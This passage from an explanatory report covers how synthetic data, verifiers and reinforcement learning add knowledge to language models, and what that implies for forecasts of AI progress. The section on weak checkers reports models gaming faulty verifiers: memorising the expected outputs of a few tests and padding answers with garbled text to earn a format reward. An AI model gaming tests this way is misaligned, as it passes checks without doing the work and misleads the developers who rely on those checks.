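|P| is the program's length in bits, and the second term is the average number of bits needed to record the data with the program's help. For the best program, the first term is the "epiplexity", the amount of structure that a learner with that much computation can extract. The second term is whatever still looks random to it. A rough estimate of epiplexity is the area between a model's loss curve during training and its final loss.

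Finzi's team tested the idea on cellular automata, rows of black and white cells in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next color from its own color and its neighbors'. They trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. Under rule 15, which produces a periodic pattern, the models quickly learned everything they could. Under rule 30 they made no progress, because the result was effectively random for them. Under rule 54 they kept improving with more compute and learned a lot of structure. All three rules are equally short, so by the usual measures none of them creates information.

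Even the order of the data can matter. Finzi's team trained models on chess games in two formats, one with the moves before the final position and one with the position first. Predicting the moves from the final position is harder, and models trained this way had higher loss but learned more structure. They later matched the other models on chess puzzles and were much better at judging which side was ahead. Both formats contain the same games, so the theorem cannot explain the difference. Finzi's team warn that epiplexity measures how much a model learns, and that what it learns may be useless for a particular task.

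### How a checker adds information

A verifier is a procedure that checks whether an answer is right. Suppose a developer generates many answers, keeps those that pass and trains on them. The training set now depends on the verifier's verdicts, S, as well as on the original data, and the limit becomes

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D) + I(X; S | D)

The last term is the information the verdicts add about X beyond what the data already contain. Each pass-or-fail verdict can add at most one bit, or at most 0.47 bits if one answer in ten passes.

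Some verifiers supply facts from outside the model, such as the result of a laboratory test, while others, such as proof checkers, only compute. A proof checker's verdict follows from the rules of logic, so someone with unlimited computing power could predict it, but a model with limited computing power often can't.

Suppose a model solves a math problem 10% of the time and a developer samples 20 answers. A checker passes every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones. On average, the developer keeps 2 right answers and 18 × 0.05 = 0.9 wrong ones, so about 69% of the training set is right. The checker has raised the share of right answers from 10% to 69%, even though the model wrote all of them.

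The same checker does much worse on harder problems:

| Model's success rate | Right answers kept, out of 20 attempts | Wrong answers kept | Share of kept answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 0.5 | 95% |
| 10% | 2 | 0.9 | 69% |
| 1% | 0.2 | 0.99 | 17% |
| 0.1% | 0.02 | 1.0 | 2% |

The accuracy of the next training set depends on why the checker passed wrong answers. If its mistakes are random and the retrained model is right 69% of the time, 98% of the next training set will be right. But suppose the checker always accepts one particular mistake, which made up 4.5% of the original answers. The first training set is again 69% right, and the other 31% consists entirely of that mistake. The checker then passes everything the retrained model writes, so the share of right answers stays at 69% in every later round.

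*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) finds this pattern more generally. Filtering improves a model at first, but in the long run the model converges to the knowledge built into the verifier, including its biases. An imperfect verifier can still help. In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), researchers at Meta and New York University trained models to compute properties of matrices and to summarize news. Both kinds of model got worse when trained on unfiltered generated data, and filtering with imperfect verifiers was enough to prevent this.

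### Self-play and reasoning models

DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero is the classic example of a system that learned from data it generated itself. It started with the rules of chess and no human games, and reached a superhuman level by playing against itself. Finzi and colleagues point out that the rules and the training program are both short, yet the trained network holds megabytes of information about openings, tactics and strategy, all of it obtained through computation.

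Games suit this method unusually well. The rules determine who won, so checking the result takes almost no effort and is never wrong. Two players who move at random will still sometimes produce a winner, so the program has something to learn from at the start. Its opponent also improves as fast as it does. But a model that writes random text will practically never prove a theorem, so language models need pre-training on human text before they can learn this way.

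DeepSeek's R1-Zero started from such a model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without human examples of reasoning. Its rewards came from simple rules that compared final answers, ran code and checked the format. The model reasoned well, but its writing was hard to read and mixed languages. For the released model, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek first trained the model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning and then used reinforcement learning. It then had the model generate many answers, kept the best and trained on about 800,000 examples, including some unrelated to reasoning. A second round of reinforcement learning followed.

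*Absolute Zero* (2025) also has the model invent its own problems. The model might write a program that reverses a list and drops the first item, and choose 3, 5, 8 as the input. A code executor runs the program, checks that it is safe and always gives the same result, and records the output 5, 3. The model can then practice predicting the output from the program and the input, finding an input that gives a certain output, or writing the program from examples. Nobody has to write the problems or the answers, but the model still starts with ordinary pre-training.

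A model can also outperform the one that wrote its training text. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, used reinforcement learning on a base model with a trillion parameters until it scored 84.2% on the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. They had the trained model solve many problems, kept the shortest correct solution to each and had the model cut redundant steps. They then trained the original base model on these solutions, and it scored 88.1%. More reinforcement learning raised the score to 92.5%. The team used no human-written solutions, but they checked the model's answers against reference answers, which supplied the outside information.

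### Mathematics

Mathematics is the strongest case for generated data because a computer can check a complete proof. The checker for the proof language Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones. The main remaining risk is that someone has stated the theorem wrongly. Li and colleagues list several systems that learned or searched using such checks, including one from DeepMind that reached the silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

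In 2026, AI systems went well beyond competition problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that solutions to the standard equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time, which settles a question open for roughly 90 years. A month later, OpenAI released results on a broad range of other problems. A model trained on these proofs would learn mathematics that no earlier human text contained.

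These results show that a model can generate new knowledge, but they don't show how it learned to. Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents found the proof after about 88 hours, and that GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to translate the finished proof into Lean and verify it. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which accompanied the October release, gives ten summaries of the model's reasoning, the number of problems attempted and estimates of the compute used, but does not describe how OpenAI trained the model. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Published work on other systems suggests that OpenAI used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, perhaps including Lean proofs, but the company has not confirmed this.

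It is also unclear what human work the model had learned from. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for almost a year with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. They used AI tools from Anthropic and OpenAI, and put all their drafts into OpenAI's Codex. Willison quotes Buckmaster as saying that OpenAI told him the model did not look up user data, but that the company did not answer when he asked whether the model had been trained on their sessions.

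### Whether reinforcement learning creates abilities

Many researchers think reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at what it could already do. They usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the model's chance of solving a problem is p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

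Suppose a model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 2% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first 60% of the time and the second never. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 6% to 30%. But given 256 attempts at each problem, it would almost always have solved both before training, and now it solves only the first.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better on one attempt, but their base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On the Minerva set of quantitative problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about nine points at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue's team read the base model's correct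 answers to 25 very hard problems and found valid reasoning for 24 of them. The pattern also held in programming, where a model can hardly pass a full set of tests by guessing.

Distillation from a stronger model did expand the range of problems a model could solve, which supports the skeptical view that new abilities have to come from outside the model. Yue's team limit their conclusion to current methods, though, and leave open whether much more reinforcement learning would change the result.

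*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained with reinforcement learning to their base models question by question, usually with thousands of attempts at each. One model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 48 questions that its base model never solved, but failed to solve 175 that its base model solved. On a graph-coloring task, a related model succeeded on a single attempt 96% of the time, compared with 12% for its base model, but both solved every problem within 2,048 attempts. On a few other tasks, reinforcement learning gave a lead that lasted up to the largest number of attempts tested.

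In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reply that a model may have learned something new even if its pass@256 falls. Developers often sample eight answers per problem during training. If one of the eight is right, the model probably succeeds about an eighth of the time and would almost certainly solve the problem in 256 attempts. More training on that problem cannot raise the model's pass@256 on it, but can make the model's answers less varied and so make it less likely to solve other problems.

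Chen's team then trained a model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts. Such problems have no effect on training in the procedure Khatri and colleagues describe, but Chen's team penalized each wrong answer, which makes the model more likely to try other approaches. On difficult benchmarks, this training raised pass@256 above the base model's.

Two smaller studies from November 2026 disagree on what happens when a model gets many attempts. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026) tracked a small model on school math problems, and *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a test with a larger one. The table compares them with a result from Chen's team on ordinary reinforcement learning.

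| Study | Model size | Success on one attempt | Success with many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangera and Gupta | 1 billion | 58.0% to 61.3% | 94.5% to 96.9% (256 attempts) |
| *What Broke & Why* | 14 billion | up 2.1 points | 66.7% to 63.3% (64 attempts) |
| Chen and colleagues, from the 5th to the 20th pass through the problems | 7 billion | 37.3% to 37.7% | 75.2% to 70.6% (256 attempts) |

Bangera and Gupta interpret their result as sharpening, since the model could already solve nearly all the problems with enough attempts. However, the share it could solve also increased.

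Most of this evidence comes from small models, but Tang and colleagues trained one with a trillion parameters. Its success rate within 1,024 attempts (pass@1024) rose early in training and then leveled off, while its success rate on one attempt kept rising. They conclude that reinforcement learning first discovers new solutions and then sharpens them, and that knowledge from pre-training sets a firm upper limit. The plateau fits that conclusion but doesn't prove it. AlphaZero had no pre-training, so the limit may come from how language models are currently trained.

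The two sides also disagree about what counts as a new ability. A language model gives every possible text some probability, however small, so in a literal sense it can already produce any proof. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates new abilities by improving simple skills that the model then combines. A model that gets each step right 60% of the time will solve a 50-step problem about once in 120 billion attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises its accuracy to 95% per step, it will solve the long problem about once in 13 attempts. Each step has only become more reliable, but for practical purposes the model can now solve a problem it couldn't solve before.

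On current evidence, reinforcement learning mainly makes models more reliable. It also adds some new solutions, but makes their answers somewhat less varied. This is enough to explain large gains in practical use, because people usually ask a model a question once rather than sampling 256 answers. A more reliable model can also attempt harder problems, which gives developers new correct answers to train on.

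### Weak checkers and expensive ones

Many tasks have no cheap and reliable verifier. A program can test whether code runs, but it cannot easily assess whether an essay is insightful or a business plan is sound. Developers often use another language model as a judge, with a written list of criteria. Li and colleagues argue that this can work if the judge stays fixed. In one of their experiments, a judge that generated its own criteria and trained repeatedly on its own verdicts became steadily harsher until it rejected nearly everything, although the answers had not changed.

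Even mathematics has this problem when the answers are not formal proofs. Tang's team first matched answers using simple rules, but these became unreliable on harder problems, where a right answer can take several forms. The team then switched to using a language model to compare each answer with a reference answer.

Models also learn to exploit faulty checkers. If a program's tests cover only three inputs, a model can pass them by storing the three expected outputs. Tang's team rewarded a model for putting its reasoning in a certain format but did not require it to stop after the answer, and the model began adding endless garbled text. Requiring a proper ending fixed the problem. Li and colleagues think models tend to learn the simplest pattern that earns the reward, which is a problem when cheating is simpler than doing the task.

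For longer tasks, developers need a training environment, which combines a simulated workplace with a verifier. For programming, it might be a copy of a software project with a bug, tools for editing and running the code, and hidden tests. If an expert paid $100 an hour needs ten hours to build each environment, ten thousand of them would cost $10 million. If the model makes 16 one-hour attempts in each environment, going through the set once takes 160,000 hours of simulation.

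Environments also become less useful as the model improves. Tang's team found that easy problems wasted compute and stalled learning, and that the difficulty had to rise with the model's ability. Developers therefore have to keep building harder environments, unless the model can invent them itself, as in *Absolute Zero*.

Some facts cannot come from computation. A model whose training data end a month before an election cannot learn who won by generating essays about it. A verifier helps only if the person who built it knows the result. When nobody knows the answer, as with the side effects of a new drug, someone has to run a trial. The results can be used to train the model or check its predictions, but collecting them may take years.

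## What the answers imply for forecasts of AI progress

Many forecasters of AI progress project how much compute developers will use, multiply it by expected software progress to get effective compute, and then estimate how capable a model with that much effective compute would be.

Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year and software improves threefold, so effective compute grows 15-fold. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) found that ten times more compute, with methods unchanged, multiplies a model's time horizon by about 2.8. Applied to effective compute, that rate would multiply the time horizon by 3.4 a year, doubling it every 6.8 months. METR measured a doubling every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

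The dispute over software progress affects the second step. If software improves tenfold a year instead of threefold, the same calculation gives a doubling every 4.7 months. The limit on human text also affects this step, because a developer without new text gets less from each additional FLOP. The dispute over verifiers affects the third step. If models learn fastest where a program can check their answers, a curve fitted to math and programming will overestimate progress on other work.

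Errors in growth rates matter more than errors in the starting point. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's o1, which had a time horizon of 39 minutes. Reaching one month of work takes about eight doublings, or 4.8 years at the old pace. If o1's true time horizon were half as long, the date would be only seven months later, whereas halving the doubling time would bring it forward by 2.4 years.

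### If compute grows more slowly

Suppose growth in training compute falls from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year while software keeps improving threefold. Effective compute then grows 7.5-fold a year instead of 15-fold. That sounds like half the progress, but capability tends to rise with the logarithm of effective compute, so the better comparison is

ln 7.5 / ln 15 = 2.01 / 2.71 = 0.74

Progress is about a quarter slower. The result changes if software progress also responds to the slowdown:

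| Software progress after the slowdown | Software gain per year | Growth in effective compute | Progress slows by | Time to make three years of progress at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3.0× | 7.5× | 26% | 4.0 years |
| Half of it depends on growth in compute | 2.4× | 5.9× | 34% | 4.6 years |
| All of it depends on growth in compute | 1.9× | 4.7× | 43% | 5.3 years |
| Faster, because developers invest more in data and verifiers | 4.0× | 10× | 15% | 3.5 years |

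The second and third rows apply if many gains from better methods appear only in larger runs. The fourth applies if developers can speed up progress with experts' time, better filters and new training environments. They would still need compute to generate synthetic text and run reinforcement learning, so the gain of 4 is only an illustration.

A slowdown of this size is plausible. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Leading developers can increase their compute faster than the world total for a while by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts the combined share of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If their compute grew fivefold a year and the total grew 2.5-fold, their share would double every year and reach 100% in about two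 years.

### A model in which methods depend on compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker assume that all software progress depends on compute, as in the third row of the table. Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, and A is the multiplier from better software, so A × C is effective compute. The second equation gives the speed at which software improves. E is the compute researchers use for experiments, λ sets how much it helps to run more experiments, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

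If E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate. If developers also split their compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions, the growth rates of A and C are both proportional to that of total compute. Halving the growth rate of compute, measured in logarithms, therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose models differ in size but share the same methods. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose roughly linearly with compute over four orders of magnitude. After an adjustment for how well each model divided its compute between size and data, a single slope explained 95% of the variation within families. But they inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks, and they did not test the second equation, which contains the disputed assumption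 that software progress depends only on compute for experiments.

OpenAI's own spending projections imply that its compute will grow at about the old rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. In the model, this delays AI that can complete one-month software tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after 2028.

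When Whitfill's team added human researchers to the second equation, their results changed only slightly. Halving the growth of compute now slowed the time horizon's growth by 45% instead of 50%. The results changed much more when the team allowed extra compute to help less at larger scales, a pattern their data weakly suggest. The delay for one-week tasks then rose from two years to seven.

### Whether compute can keep growing to 2030

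In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* asked whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until the end of the decade. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by then, which is about 10,000 times as much as GPT-4 used. Epoch AI estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow:

| Constraint | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) |
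|---|---|
| Electric power, with training spread over several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data, including images and video | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency, the delay from steps that must happen in order | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² |

Epoch AI expected power to run short first and chips second. It left open whether companies would be willing to spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required.

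The largest training run so far, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, is close to this path. Epoch AI measured growth from Llama 3.1 405B, which used about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024. Fourfold growth each year from there gives 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP by September 2026, when OpenAI released Astra. Astra used an estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The forecast looks less accurate when measured from GPT-4, because compute grew only about threefold a year between GPT-4 and Astra.

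Training compute would have to grow about 3.5-fold a year from Astra to reach the projected 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030. If it grew 2.5-fold a year, the largest run would use about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a quarter of the projection. If chips ran at a third of peak 8-bit speed for nine months, the projected run would need about 13 million H100s, more than eight times the capacity of the largest known data center today.

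In a follow-up, *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI still expected the main trends to last until 2030. The most credible reasons it gave for a break were a loss of investor confidence, strict regulation, or shortages of chips or energy, which would slow progress, and substantial automation of AI research, which could speed it up.

*Slowdown After 2028*, an online essay, is more pessimistic. It forecasts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, about when natural text runs out. At that rate, repeating the scaling of the roughly six years since ChatGPT would take 20 to 25 years. The essay's longest timelines also assume that reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities a base model already has. If generated data and verifiers can teach models new skills, progress could slow much less than compute growth does.

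### The argument that software alone could accelerate

Developers already use AI to help with AI research. If AI systems could do all of it, better algorithms would let the same chips run more AI researchers, who would find still better algorithms. Progress could then accelerate even if nobody installed another chip. *When AI Builds AI*, CSET's report on an expert workshop, describes a split between observers who see a path to such acceleration and others who regard AI research tools as an ordinary extension of existing software.

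Whether the loop accelerates depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose better software lets the same chips run proportionally more AI researchers, and that the first doubling of software quality takes a year. Call r the number of times software quality doubles, in the long run, for each doubling of research effort. In a simple version of the model, the doublings take:

| r | First doubling | Second | Third |
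|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |

Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate that r is about 0.95 for OpenAI when researchers and compute for experiments grow together. Researchers account for about two-thirds of the effect, so adding researchers without compute gives an r of roughly 0.64. On these figures, software progress with a fixed stock of chips would slow down. But the figures describe human researchers at one company, and AI researchers could become more skilled as well as more numerous.

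### Limits from experiments and parallel work

Researchers need compute to test their ideas. In its main model, Whitfill's team assumes that compute for experiments is the only limit, so extra researchers add nothing. This assumption rules out an acceleration from software alone.

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, another online essay, argues that labor must matter more than this. It imagines three companies:

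| Company | Researchers and engineers | Time to work |
|---|---|---|
| SlowCorp | 800 | 1 week |
| NormalCorp | 4,000 | 1 year |
| AutomatedCorp | 200,000 | 50 years |

SlowCorp's staff are also less able. By the essay's rough guess, NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's total progress in a tenth of the time or less. If a shortage of labor would hold SlowCorp back, AutomatedCorp's extra labor should put it well ahead of NormalCorp. The comparison is some evidence for this, but extra labor could bring diminishing returns. Hiring helps a company a lot when it has too few researchers to use its chips well, but may help much less once it plans its experiments carefully.

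If useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips could run fewer and fewer experiments. Commenters on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* dispute that experiments have to grow this way.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) raises a separate objection to standard models, which assume that enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them, test them and then repeat the process. AI research also has steps that must happen in order. More chips allow more experiments at once, but researchers still have to wait for one result before planning the next experiment.

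A million AI researchers would also have to avoid duplicating one another's work. They might coordinate better than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and results immediately. But copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots. Trammell suggests a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr.

He calls the tools for dividing and combining research "parallelization technology" and distinguishes three outcomes. If these tools improve at least as fast as research effort grows, the standard result holds. If they improve more slowly than research effort but faster than the technology being developed, progress still accelerates without limit, but less quickly. If they improve only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automation may raise the rate of progress once without making it accelerate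 indefinitely.

Nobody has good estimates of how fast tools for coordinating AI agents improve. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same task, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring each group's progress over a fixed period. Researchers could then see how many agents can work on a task before adding more stops helping, and whether better coordination tools raise that number.

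### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best evidence on AI's current effect on AI research. Over 11 weeks, METR staff reviewed Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 of its employees. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

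The published measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including every developer's models gives a ratio of 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because it tunes its models less to benchmarks than other developers do.

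*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's team is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. The team tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

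To double the pace of overall progress, software would have to improve well over twice as fast. If index scores rise with the logarithm of effective compute, doubling the pace means that effective compute grows 225-fold a year (15 × 15) instead of 15-fold. With training compute still growing fivefold, software would have to improve 45-fold a year instead of threefold, which is 3.5 times as fast on a logarithmic scale. If software was already improving tenfold a year, it would have to improve 2.7 times as fast on that scale.

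In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) makes a similar calculation and extends it to researchers' work. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. She assumes that software now improves two to three times as fast as before, and that labor and compute for experiments matter equally. AI would then have to speed up labor by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. If labor's weight were two-thirds, as in the OpenAI estimate, the speedup would be only three to five times. Cotra raises her four-to-nine range to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic employees informally report a speedup of about 12 times.

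Large gains in one activity can produce small gains overall. In an online discussion of an essay by METR's Thomas Kwa, one commenter considers researchers who used to spend half their time on work other than coding. If that work is a strict bottleneck, even infinitely fast coding would at most double their output.

If AI labor did double the pace of progress, Whitfill's team was wrong to leave labor out of its main model. METR's published finding rules out faster growth in training compute, but growth in compute for experiments could still have contributed to the doubling. The result also doesn't show that software progress could accelerate without more chips, because Anthropic was adding chips throughout the period.

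*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that METR's team found no clear bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but that Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) As ideas get harder to find, AI assistance also has to keep growing just to hold progress at the new pace, let alone speed it up further.

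### How earlier forecasts turned out

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
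|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of hard math problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% reliability | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
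| AI solves a major open math problem | About 2054 (median of AI researchers surveyed in 2024) | 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were higher than most, but he still underestimated progress. He said that in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also said he had failed to appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

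Both mistakes were about how much capability the inputs would produce. Training compute grew no faster than forecasters had reason to expect, and most leading models before Astra used less than the trend implied. Forecasters were surprised by how much developers gained from reinforcement learning and longer answers. Part of that surprise was about inputs, because the early growth in compute used for reinforcement learning is hidden in the total for training compute.

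Forecasts can also go wrong in translating effective compute into capability, as one did in mathematics. Todd expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights than there turned out to be, and gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a major open problem by the end of 2027.

Forecasters also underestimated how soon AI would speed up research. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), eight experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute would grow three times as fast for some two-year period before 2029, and ten superforecasters gave 8%. METR's estimate of a doubling at one company falls short of that threefold increase, but it makes the superforecasters' 8% look too low.

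Forecasts of wider economic effects were more accurate. Most forecasters expected little change in total output or employment by now, and Todd finds that they were right. Input-based models predict performance on tests and software tasks, so forecasting economic growth also requires estimating how quickly companies can put those abilities to use.
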